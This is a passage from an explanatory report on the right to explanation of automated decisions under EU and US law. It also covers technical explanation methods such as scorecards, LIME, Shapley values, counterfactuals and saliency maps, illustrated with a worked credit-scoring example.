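*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, takes the opposite view. It notes that both laws use the word "meaningful" and that the Court interpreted the word in the GDPR by asking what people need the information for. On this reading, a deployer must disclose which data it used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome. This is persuasive at least where the model's output decided the matter,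 because the output is then the main element of the decision, and "the score was too low" explains very little.

BEUC goes further and wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased training data or missing human oversight. That seems too much to expect of Article 86. A bank can describe what its own credit officer did, but it may know little about the training data if the software company left the details out of the instructions.

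**Exceptions.** EU or national law can restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation, which also applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. For the refused borrower, the Consumer Credit Directive probably displaces most of Article 86 too, since Article 18 of the directive already gives her an explanation that covers the automated processing. The job applicant whose recruiter saw her score while reading her application gains most from Article 86, because the GDPR's right probably doesn't cover her and she has no equivalent of the credit directive.

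The right has practical weaknesses. Article 86 sets no deadline for the deployer to reply, and it requires an explanation only if the person asks for one. BEUC wants the Commission's guidance to encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked and to give reasons quickly if they refuse a request.

The Act's list of fines does not include Article 86 either. The European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendment that member states must still set penalties for any infringement, so the consequences may differ between countries. A legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, considers how affected people could enforce the article themselves and discusses damages claims under the GDPR and Austrian equal treatment law.

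### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The same ministry's consumer manual, Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the date the right would start to apply, which was correct at the time. The amendment then postponed the rules that define a high-risk system without mentioning the right, which depends on them.

People can arguably already use Article 86. Under Article 113 of the Act, every provision without its own date applies from August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment didn't change this general date. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also notes that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their dates. Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can check whether recruitment software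 is on that list.

An employer can reply that it has no "high-risk" system in the legal sense yet, because the article that gives listed systems this status doesn't apply until December 2027. The German law firm SZA's description of the change fits this reading, since it says that companies that deploy Annex III systems will have to meet the obligations from December 2027. Neither firm's general description settles the point for Article 86.

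The exemption for systems already on the market strengthens the employer's position. Article 111(2) exempts the "operators" of these systems, who include deployers, from "this Regulation", which includes Article 86. Read literally, it would also remove the Article 50 notice duties for high-risk systems, which seems unintended. A court might therefore limit the exemption to duties that depend on high-risk status, but these would still include the duty in Article 86.

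An applicant who asks for an explanation today therefore has an arguable case but would probably lose it. The exemption could also outlast December 2027. If the bank's scoring model was on the market before that date and its design stays the same, the bank might never owe an Article 86 explanation for it. EDRi warns that the transitional rule encourages providers to launch systems before the deadline. Losing this right to an explanation would matter more to job applicants than to borrowers, who also have the credit directive.

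### Principal reasons in US credit law

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require reasons whether a branch manager or an algorithm made the decision.

A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that her credit score was too low.

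The official commentary on the regulation adds some detail:

- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason because the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

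"Length of employment" can therefore be a sufficient reason. The borrower in the earlier example would learn that her four months in the job hurt her application, but not how much they mattered or how long she would have to stay. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the agency's name, her score and the key factors that lowered it. The lender has to derive the reasons from its model, and the regulation largely lets it choose how.

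The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, addressed what this means for complex models in two circulars, both since withdrawn. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

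The second circular, CFPB (2023), is about the checklist of reasons on the sample form in Regulation B. Lenders may not tick the nearest reason if it doesn't describe what happened. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be wrong. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

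The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. *CFPB withdrawing more than a decade of guidance materials* (2025), from ICBA, a trade association for community banks, reports that acting director Russell Vought ordered the withdrawal after a review and that he objected to inconsistent interpretations.

The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B. The circulars only interpreted existing duties, and the regulation does not exempt models that are hard to explain. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, made the same point in the title of its response, *Continued Vitality of 67 Withdrawn CFPB Guidance Documents* (2025).

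Lenders have nevertheless lost a clear statement of what the regulator expected, and borrowers can no longer cite it. The footnote on validating post hoc explanations is probably the greatest loss, because Regulation B doesn't discuss such explanations. A refused applicant can still sue, and in an individual case a court can award up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of her actual losses.

### Enforcement in Europe

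IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to be transparent about its automated refusal of a credit card application. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* dates the fine to 31 May 2023. The customer had a good credit record and a regular high income, and the bank answered his questions with general remarks about its scoring procedure.

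Hamburg had a similar case two years later. The city's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. The fine was lower because the company had worked hard to improve its process and had cooperated with the authority. The company accepted the fine.

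In both cases, the company had apparently told its customers too little. Unlike the Vienna court in CK's case, the authorities did not have to decide whether a detailed explanation matched what the model had computed. Refused customers are less likely to complain if the company sends them a fluent but inaccurate explanation, so such a company is much harder to catch.

Other cases have challenged the automated decision itself. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* describes a complaint by the privacy group noyb after an energy supplier rejected a customer because of an automated credit score. On 25 September 2025, the Austrian authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had violated Article 22. It restricted the agency's processing and ordered both companies to disclose information. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on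 auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a regional court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance.

**Uber and Ola.** The most important rulings on work came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them British, had asked how the companies' software treated them. Some had lost access to their Uber accounts after the software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed these cases, but the court found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

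Uber therefore had to explain the decisions. The court also ordered it to disclose how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set pay, and ordered Ola to explain its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding this information altogether, almost two years before the Court of Justice ruled similarly. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments for failing to explain two of the account closures adequately.

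That sum is larger than the Hamburg fine, although it concerned only two drivers, because the penalty grew every day Uber failed to comply. Daily penalties suit explanation duties well because they make it costly to keep withholding the explanation, whereas a single fine punishes a past refusal.

Drivers now have a more specific right under Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must explain decisions that an automated system takes or supports. If a platform suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Because the duty also covers decisions a system merely supports, a driver in this position wouldn't have to prove that the human review was only symbolic.

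### What each explanation must contain

| Regime | Decisions covered | Required content | What the organisation may leave out | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The personal data used, and the procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result | The full algorithm; trade secrets, if an authority or court agrees | On request, normally within a month |
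| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Possibly the model's internal logic | On request, with no deadline; in effect probably from December 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effect on the decision | Not specified | On request |
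| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platforms' decisions about workers that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation of the decision; written reasons for the most serious ones | Not specified | Without undue delay; written reasons by the day the decision takes effect |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals of credit, with or without AI | The specific principal reasons, usually no more than four | How or why each factor counted against the applicant | Within 30 days, or on request |
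| California regulations | Significant decisions without human involvement | The purpose, the logic, the outcome and how the business used the output | Separate accounts of each result, if it used the system on the person more than four times in a year | On request, from January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse decisions that a system materially influenced | A description of the decision and the system's role in it | The main reasons, which the statute does not expressly require | Within 30 days, from January 2027 unless litigation delays it |

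## Explanation methods for scoring models

Lenders, employers and benefit offices often use models that turn a table of facts about a person into a score. The rules on explaining a refusal mostly let the organisation choose the explanation method, and the established methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, even when the calculations are correct.

A small invented credit model is enough to show why:

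score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt, minus 40 if debt exceeds 10 and the applicant has under 12 months at her address

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves scores of 620 or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000, debts of €15,000 and six months at her address scores 600 + 60 − 45 − 40 = 575, so the lender refuses her.

### Scorecards and additive models

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how lenders usually derive the points on a scorecard. They first sort each characteristic into bands and calculate each band's *weight of evidence*, which compares how common the band is among borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid. If 30% of borrowers who defaulted had lived at their address for under a year, but only 10% of those who repaid had, the band's weight of evidence is the natural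 logarithm of 0.30/0.10, about 1.1.

A regression then multiplies this value by a coefficient that accounts for the other characteristics, and the lender converts the result into points. If the coefficient is 1 and every 20 points double the odds of repayment, a recent move would lower the score by about 32 points.

Everyone in the band loses the same 32 points. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a borrower who uses 85% of her card limit gets the same weight of evidence whether she has a clean 15-year credit history or a two-year history with recent missed payments. This makes a scorecard easy to read but can make it less accurate.

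A *generalised additive model* replaces the bands with curves. It has the form

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where each curve g shows how one input raises or lowers the score. An analyst can plot every curve and check, for example, that more missed payments never improve a score. Explainable boosting machines, a popular type, learn these curves from many small decision trees.

Finding reasons in an additive model is simple. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo (2022), compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve. Each input's contribution is the difference between the two applicants' scores on that input's curve. Without the 40-point penalty, the applicant in the example would score 615 and still be refused. Compared with a reference applicant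 who earns €40,000 and owes €5,000, she loses 20 points for income and 30 for debt.

The penalty complicates this because it depends on two inputs at once. Some additive models allow pairs of inputs, and an analyst can plot each pair as a coloured map, so the full example still counts as inherently interpretable. But the lender has to divide 40 points between debt and address, and the formula has no rule for doing so.

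The US rules don't settle this either. The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, suggests finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. That works if each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard, but here the 40 points belong to debt and address jointly.

The penalty also causes a sudden drop in the score. The applicant would score 630 with debts of €10,000 but about 590 with €10,100. Nair and colleagues argue that no lender can justify such jumps to an applicant, and they say the same of scorecards that put continuous inputs into bands. This criticism is fair, although lenders often regard such scorecards as the transparent option. A borrower with 11 months at her address could reasonably ask why one more month should change her score.

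Additive models can also be hard to read in practice. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the maps for pairs of inputs often have contours too irregular to check meaningfully against expert knowledge. Koike restricted each map to one simple shape, a lopsided hill, and got accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six benchmarks.

### LIME

Many lenders use models with hundreds or thousands of decision trees, which have no curves to plot. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which can explain any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It works in four steps:

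1. Create several thousand variants of the applicant by changing her inputs at random.
2. Run the model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results, using only a few inputs.

The slopes of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

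Here f is the lender's model, z is a variant and π(z) is its weight. The first term measures how poorly g approximates f near the applicant. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any g with more than five inputs.

The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If LIME uses only debts between €13,000 and €17,000 in the example, and similarly small changes in the other inputs, the penalty applies to every variant, so LIME finds slopes of exactly −3 for debt, +2 for income and 0 for address. The lender could write: "Among applicants close to you, each extra €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 3 points, and each extra €1,000 of income raises it by 2."

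This is accurate, but it does not show the penalty. The applicant is 45 points short, so she might conclude she must repay all €15,000, when repaying €5,000 would be enough.

A wider neighbourhood gives a different slope. With debts of €5,000, €10,000, €15,000, €20,000 and €25,000 and everything else unchanged, the scores are 645, 630, 575, 560 and 545. If all five count equally, the best-fitting line falls by 5.4 points per €1,000 of debt. This slope reflects the penalty but is too steep on both sides of the threshold, where each extra €1,000 lowers the score by 3 points.

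Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for credit refusals when the refused applicant and the approved reference are too far apart for one straight line to fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model bends sharply even close to the applicant. They suggested measuring how well the line fits and reporting the result with the explanation. A lender could do this in its internal file, even if not in its letters.

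Because the sampling is random, two runs can give the same applicant somewhat different slopes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty in the method.

Software errors can also make explanations wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes how the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed the sign of every slope. The researchers caught the error and added an automatic test that checks LIME's explanation of a model whose score is known to rise with one input. A lender that made the same mistake could tell applicants that their savings had lowered their scores when the savings had raised them.

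LIME is more convincing as a tool for developers than as a way to explain decisions to borrowers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A rough explanation was enough to reveal that the classifier was untrustworthy, but a refused borrower needs a more precise one.

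### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's output among its inputs and called the method SHAP.

In the simplest version, *Baseline Shapley*, the lender chooses a baseline applicant and changes her inputs one at a time into those of the refused applicant, recording how far the score moves at each step. The order of the changes can matter, so the lender repeats this for every order and takes the average. The formula for input i is

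φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and n is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S change before i.

Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant with an income of €40,000, debts of €5,000 and 36 months at her address. She scores 665, 90 points more than the refused applicant.

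| Order of changes | Income | Debt | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, address | −20 | −30 | −40 |
| Income, address, debt | −20 | −70 | 0 |
| Debt, income, address | −20 | −30 | −40 |
| Debt, address, income | −20 | −30 | −40 |
| Address, income, debt | −20 | −70 | 0 |
| Address, debt, income | −20 | −70 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−20** | **−50** | **−20** |

Income always lowers the score by 20 points. The 40-point penalty applies only when both the debt and address conditions hold, so in each order it counts toward whichever of the two changes later. Each changes later in half of the orders, so each one's average share of the penalty is 20 points.

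Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the output among the inputs that has three properties:

- The contributions add up to the difference being explained, here −90.
- An input that is missing gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that an input matters more, or equally, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution doesn't fall.

They also showed that LIME's usual weights don't guarantee these properties, but that a different weighting of the samples makes the same kind of regression produce Shapley values. They called this variant Kernel SHAP.

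Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) objected in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness result means little in practice. It applies only after someone has defined what it means for an input to be missing, and researchers have defined this in many ways, with very different results. The objection seems right, because the theorem justifies splitting the penalty equally in the example but doesn't justify comparing the applicant with someone who earns €40,000.

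**Computation.** Three inputs have eight combinations, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about a billion. Nair and colleagues consider exact calculation practical up to around 20 inputs. With more inputs, analysts can group them, sample some of the combinations, or use an algorithm designed for one type of model.

*TreeSHAP* is the usual choice for models made of decision trees. It works through each tree separately and adds up the results, so it doesn't have to try every combination of inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes its two versions in detail. *Interventional* TreeSHAP compares the applicant with a set of real baseline applicants and gives exact results for that set. *Path-dependent* TreeSHAP needs no baseline set. When a tree splits on a missing input, the method follows both branches and weights them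 by how many training examples went each way.

### How the baseline changes the reasons

Now suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has the same income and address history but owes only €5,000. This baseline applicant scores 645. Only debt differs between the two, so the method attributes the entire 70-point difference, including the whole penalty, to debt.

| Baseline (income, debt, months) | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Address | What the lender would write |
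|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 5, 36 | 665 | −20 | −50 | −20 | "We refused you mainly because of your debts. Your income and the short time at your address also counted against you." |
| 30, 5, 6 | 645 | 0 | −70 | 0 | "We refused you because of your debts." |

Both letters are correct about the same model and applicant. They differ because the lender compared her with different people in each. If she received the second letter, she would never learn that her recent move played a part, so she couldn't object if the lender had the date wrong.

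Nair and colleagues list several possible baselines. Lenders commonly use a near-perfect applicant, though a median one would arguably be more reasonable. The nearest applicant who would be approved is more useful to the person refused, but this baseline varies by applicant, so the lender's procedure is harder to explain. In their own example, Nair and colleagues used the 75th percentile of each input.

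Under the CFPB's commentary, US lenders may identify the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the average for either all applicants or those at or slightly above the passing score. They may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either comparison. The two averages can produce different reasons. If people who barely pass have debts almost as high as the refused applicant's, debt would hardly appear as a reason in a comparison with them.

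Sudjianto and Burakov measured how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for refusing credit, using a simulation with realistic credit records. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from one group to the other changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which removed the model's errors, changed it for only about 7%.

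One applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of her card limit. When she was compared with the random group, missed payments were by far the leading reason, and her card use slightly favoured her. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments but used only 27% of their limits on average, so comparing her with them made card use the leading reason. This case was chosen because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large.

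A lender could reduce the problem by naming the comparison in the letter: "Compared with a typical approved applicant, you have higher debts, a lower income and less time at your address." This would let the applicant see what kind of claim the lender is making, and would also reveal an odd baseline. Chen and colleagues show that if the baseline sets every input to zero, the contribution of an applicant's sex can be zero or −10 depending on whether the data code men as 0 or 1, even though the two models are equivalent.

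### Correlated inputs

Credit data contain many inputs that rise and fall together, such as total debt, card balances and the share of a credit limit in use, and this can push an important reason down the list. In the example without the penalty, debt lowers the applicant's score by 30 points and income lowers it by 20. Suppose the lender replaces the debt figure with two almost identical figures from different credit agencies and subtracts 1.5 points per €1,000 of each. Her score stays the same, but each debt figure now contributes −15, so income becomes the leading reason.

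The usual remedy is to group related inputs and calculate one contribution for each group. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how a lender can form groups that match reasons it could communicate, such as "credit history", and then name the groups with the largest contributions.

Nair and colleagues applied this to an invented applicant with an 86% risk of default. Calculated separately, three measures of late payment accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference from the baseline, and the age of her credit history accounted for 27%. Calculated as a group, the late-payment measures accounted for 76%, which made late payment the obvious main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' separate values, so lenders can't always get the group's figure by adding them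 up.

Correlation also complicates filling in a missing input. *Marginal* Shapley values draw its value from all applicants, even if the result is an implausible person, such as someone with no debts who uses 90% of their card limit. *Conditional* Shapley values draw it only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already filled in. The combinations are then realistic, but an input can get credit merely because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality risk model that did not include body mass index. Conditional values still ranked it as important because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

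A US lender's stated reasons must relate to factors it actually scored, so it should be careful with conditional values, which can attribute part of a score to a factor the model never used. Conditional values are more useful to an auditor checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through other inputs.

The choice can also affect the example. Suppose 30% of past applicants had debts above €10,000, half of those had moved within the past year, and 20% of all applicants had moved within the past year. The average applicant would then lose 6 points through the penalty. The refused applicant loses 40, which leaves a difference of 34 points to divide.

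| Method | Debt | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal values (interventional TreeSHAP) | −15 | −19 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, if the tree splits on debt first | −21 | −13 |
| Conditional values, calculated exactly | −12 | −22 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is meant to approximate the conditional values, but here it ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. In the full model, the separate penalty of 3 points per €1,000 would probably keep debt in first place. In a closer case, a software setting unknown to the applicant could determine which reason the lender gives first.

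### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, without dividing up the score. In the example, it could read: "If your debts had been €10,000 instead of €15,000, we would have approved your application." The penalty would then not have applied, and the score would have been 600 + 60 − 30 = 630.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a search problem. The computer looks for an altered applicant x′ who minimises

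λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the new score is from the target y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. The computer repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. A lender would normally change the first part so that it penalises only scores below 620, since 630 is just as good for the applicant.

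They define the distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the *median absolute deviation* of input k, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes euros and months comparable. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which are easier to read.

Suppose the typical variation is €10,000 for income, €5,000 for debt and 24 months for time at the address.

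| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debts of €10,000 | 630 | 1.00 |
| Income of €52,500 | 620 | 2.25 |
| 12 months at the address | 615 (still refused) | – |
| 12 months at the address and debts of €13,000 | 621 | 0.65 |
| 12 months at the address and income of €32,500 | 620 | 0.50 |

The search would therefore choose the last option, and the lender would write: "If you had lived at your address for 12 months and earned €32,500, we would have approved your application." But if debts typically varied by €25,000, repaying €5,000 would have a distance of only 0.20 and would rank first. The distance function affects this advice much as the baseline affects the Shapley reasons.

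Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, helps with this because the applicant may have savings but no prospect of a pay rise. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why one short answer may not be enough. Necessary reasons for a result are concise but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but there can be very many of them. The example has no necessary reason, because no single input has to change in every route to approval.

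An unrestricted search for changes that would alter a model's output can suggest impossible ones. Wachter and colleagues tested their search on a model that predicts law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Before they adjusted the distance function, one suggested change required a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. The search also gave race fractional and negative values, although the data had only 0 and 1.

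They fixed this by scaling the inputs and forcing race to take one of its two values. In some of the resulting counterfactuals, Black students would have had an average predicted grade if they had been white and had a slightly different exam score. Nobody can act on that, but it shows that the model depends on race. However, a counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

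A lender has to specify which inputs can't change, which can move in only one direction and which must move together. For example, the number of months at an address can only increase unless the applicant moves, and a lower card balance also lowers the share of the credit limit in use.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) uses such limits to measure how often a permitted change to one input would reverse the decision. Suppose the applicant could reduce her debts to any multiple of €1,000 from €0 to €14,000, raise her income by up to €6,000, or wait up to a year. Eleven of the 15 possible debt levels lead to approval, so debt scores 73%. Income and address score zero because no permitted change to either is enough by itself, yet the Shapley letter with the first baseline listed both as reasons.

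The same problem appeared in real home equity loan records, where 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations listed no single input that the borrower could change to get approval. Such explanations can still be true, since an old bankruptcy may well be the reason for a refusal. But a borrower who treats them as advice could spend a year on changes that don't lead to approval.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify further assumptions. One is that each suggested change corresponds to a real action with no side effects. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose points because she has been in the new job only a short time. Another is that the model stays the same. If the lender raises its cut-off to 640 while the applicant repays the €5,000, her 630 points will no longer be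 enough. The sentence about €10,000 is true of the past decision, and the lender should explain that it covers only that decision unless it intends to keep it as a promise.

### The case for inherently interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making serious decisions should use models that people can understand, instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is either secret or too complicated to understand.

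Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because if it were, the organisation could use the explanation as its model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for one in ten, and nobody knows which ones. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can give the wrong reasons. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in US data. An explanation based on race could then reproduce its predictions accurately, even though the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending.

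She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts. She reports that COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, was no more accurate than a three-rule model that used only age and past offences. With so many inputs, most people's forms will contain at least one error if staff mistype 1% of the entries. In a project on New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while readable results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more.

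In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson go further and doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black-box model.

The faithfulness argument works well against LIME, which fits a second model to imitate the first. It is weaker against Baseline Shapley and counterfactuals, which run the lender's actual model on altered inputs. A counterfactual such as "With debts of €10,000 you would have scored 630" is exactly true, however complicated the model is. But it is only a small part of the truth, and an applicant can't tell from it what the lender left out.

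Recent comparisons give Rudin partial support on accuracy:

- In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, as riskier than a random negative one.
- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It matched XGBoost, a leading tree-based black box, on two datasets and fell slightly short on three.
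- *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. But it also notes that boosted trees generally beat neural networks there, so boosted trees are the harder test.
- Nair and colleagues forced a neural network to treat more missed payments and similar warning signs as never reducing risk. Its AUC on new data was 0.797, compared with 0.787 without the constraint.

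*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. Methods designed to produce short models took much longer to train. The ranking of methods was less predictable for sorting cases into classes, which is closer to what lenders do. A lender that finds one simple model inaccurate may therefore find another more accurate.

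The loss of accuracy from using a readable model is thus usually small but not always zero. A difference of 0.017 in AUC means the additive model ranks 17 more pairs in every 1,000 wrongly. For a large lender, this could mean more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. Those people have an interest in accuracy as well as in explanations.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* concludes that an accurate black box with explanations added afterwards performs well. The explanations retained most of what the additive model would have shown, and at typical levels of correlation between inputs the loss was 1–2% of the variation explained. This figure is an average over many predictions, so the loss may be larger for an individual applicant, who has a right to the reasons for her own refusal.

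Ribeiro and colleagues make a more practical case for methods that can explain any model. An organisation that uses such a method can compare several models in the same way and isn't tied to one type. They add that models in a readable form aren't always readable, since nobody can follow a linear formula with hundreds of inputs.

A readable model also requires a choice of baseline. The formula in the example fits on two lines, yet it still produced two different letters depending on the baseline. But a readable model can be checked. If the lender published the formula along with its reasons, the applicant, a consumer group or a regulator could redo the sum and find the 40-point penalty, whichever baseline the lender had used.

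Companies have a commercial reason to avoid interpretable models. Rudin notes that a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could work out the scores themselves, and she thinks only policy can solve this. She proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A lender could escape that rule by pointing to a gap of 0.017 in performance. As a milder alternative, she proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In the EU, a provider could put that comparison in its technical file.

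## Explanation methods for image models and medical devices

A lender can give "debts" or "time at your address" as reasons for a refusal because both are inputs to its scoring model. The inputs to a chest X-ray model are pixel brightness values, and an image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 of them. No single value can serve as a reason for the model's output, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and the heart in another.

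Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe a mismatch between the numbers a network computes with and the concepts people think in. Most explanation methods for images produce a *saliency map*, or heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the result. The map shows where the evidence was but does not name it.

Suppose hospital software flags a collapsed lung and its heatmap highlights the upper left chest. The software may have detected the thin line of the lung's edge, as a radiologist may assume. It may instead have detected a chest drain, which a model can learn to recognise because patients already being treated for a collapsed lung often have one. If the drain lies close to the lung's edge, the heatmap could look the same in both cases.

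### Gradients and integrated gradients

*Gradient saliency* is the simplest method. For each pixel, it calculates how much the model's score S would change if the pixel's brightness xᵢ increased very slightly. This is the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, and pixels with large gradients stand out on the map.

Because the gradient covers only tiny changes, it can miss inputs that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a model that has a single input:

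f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0. This suggests that x has no influence, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their own method, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along the way from a baseline image x′, often a completely black one, to the real image x:

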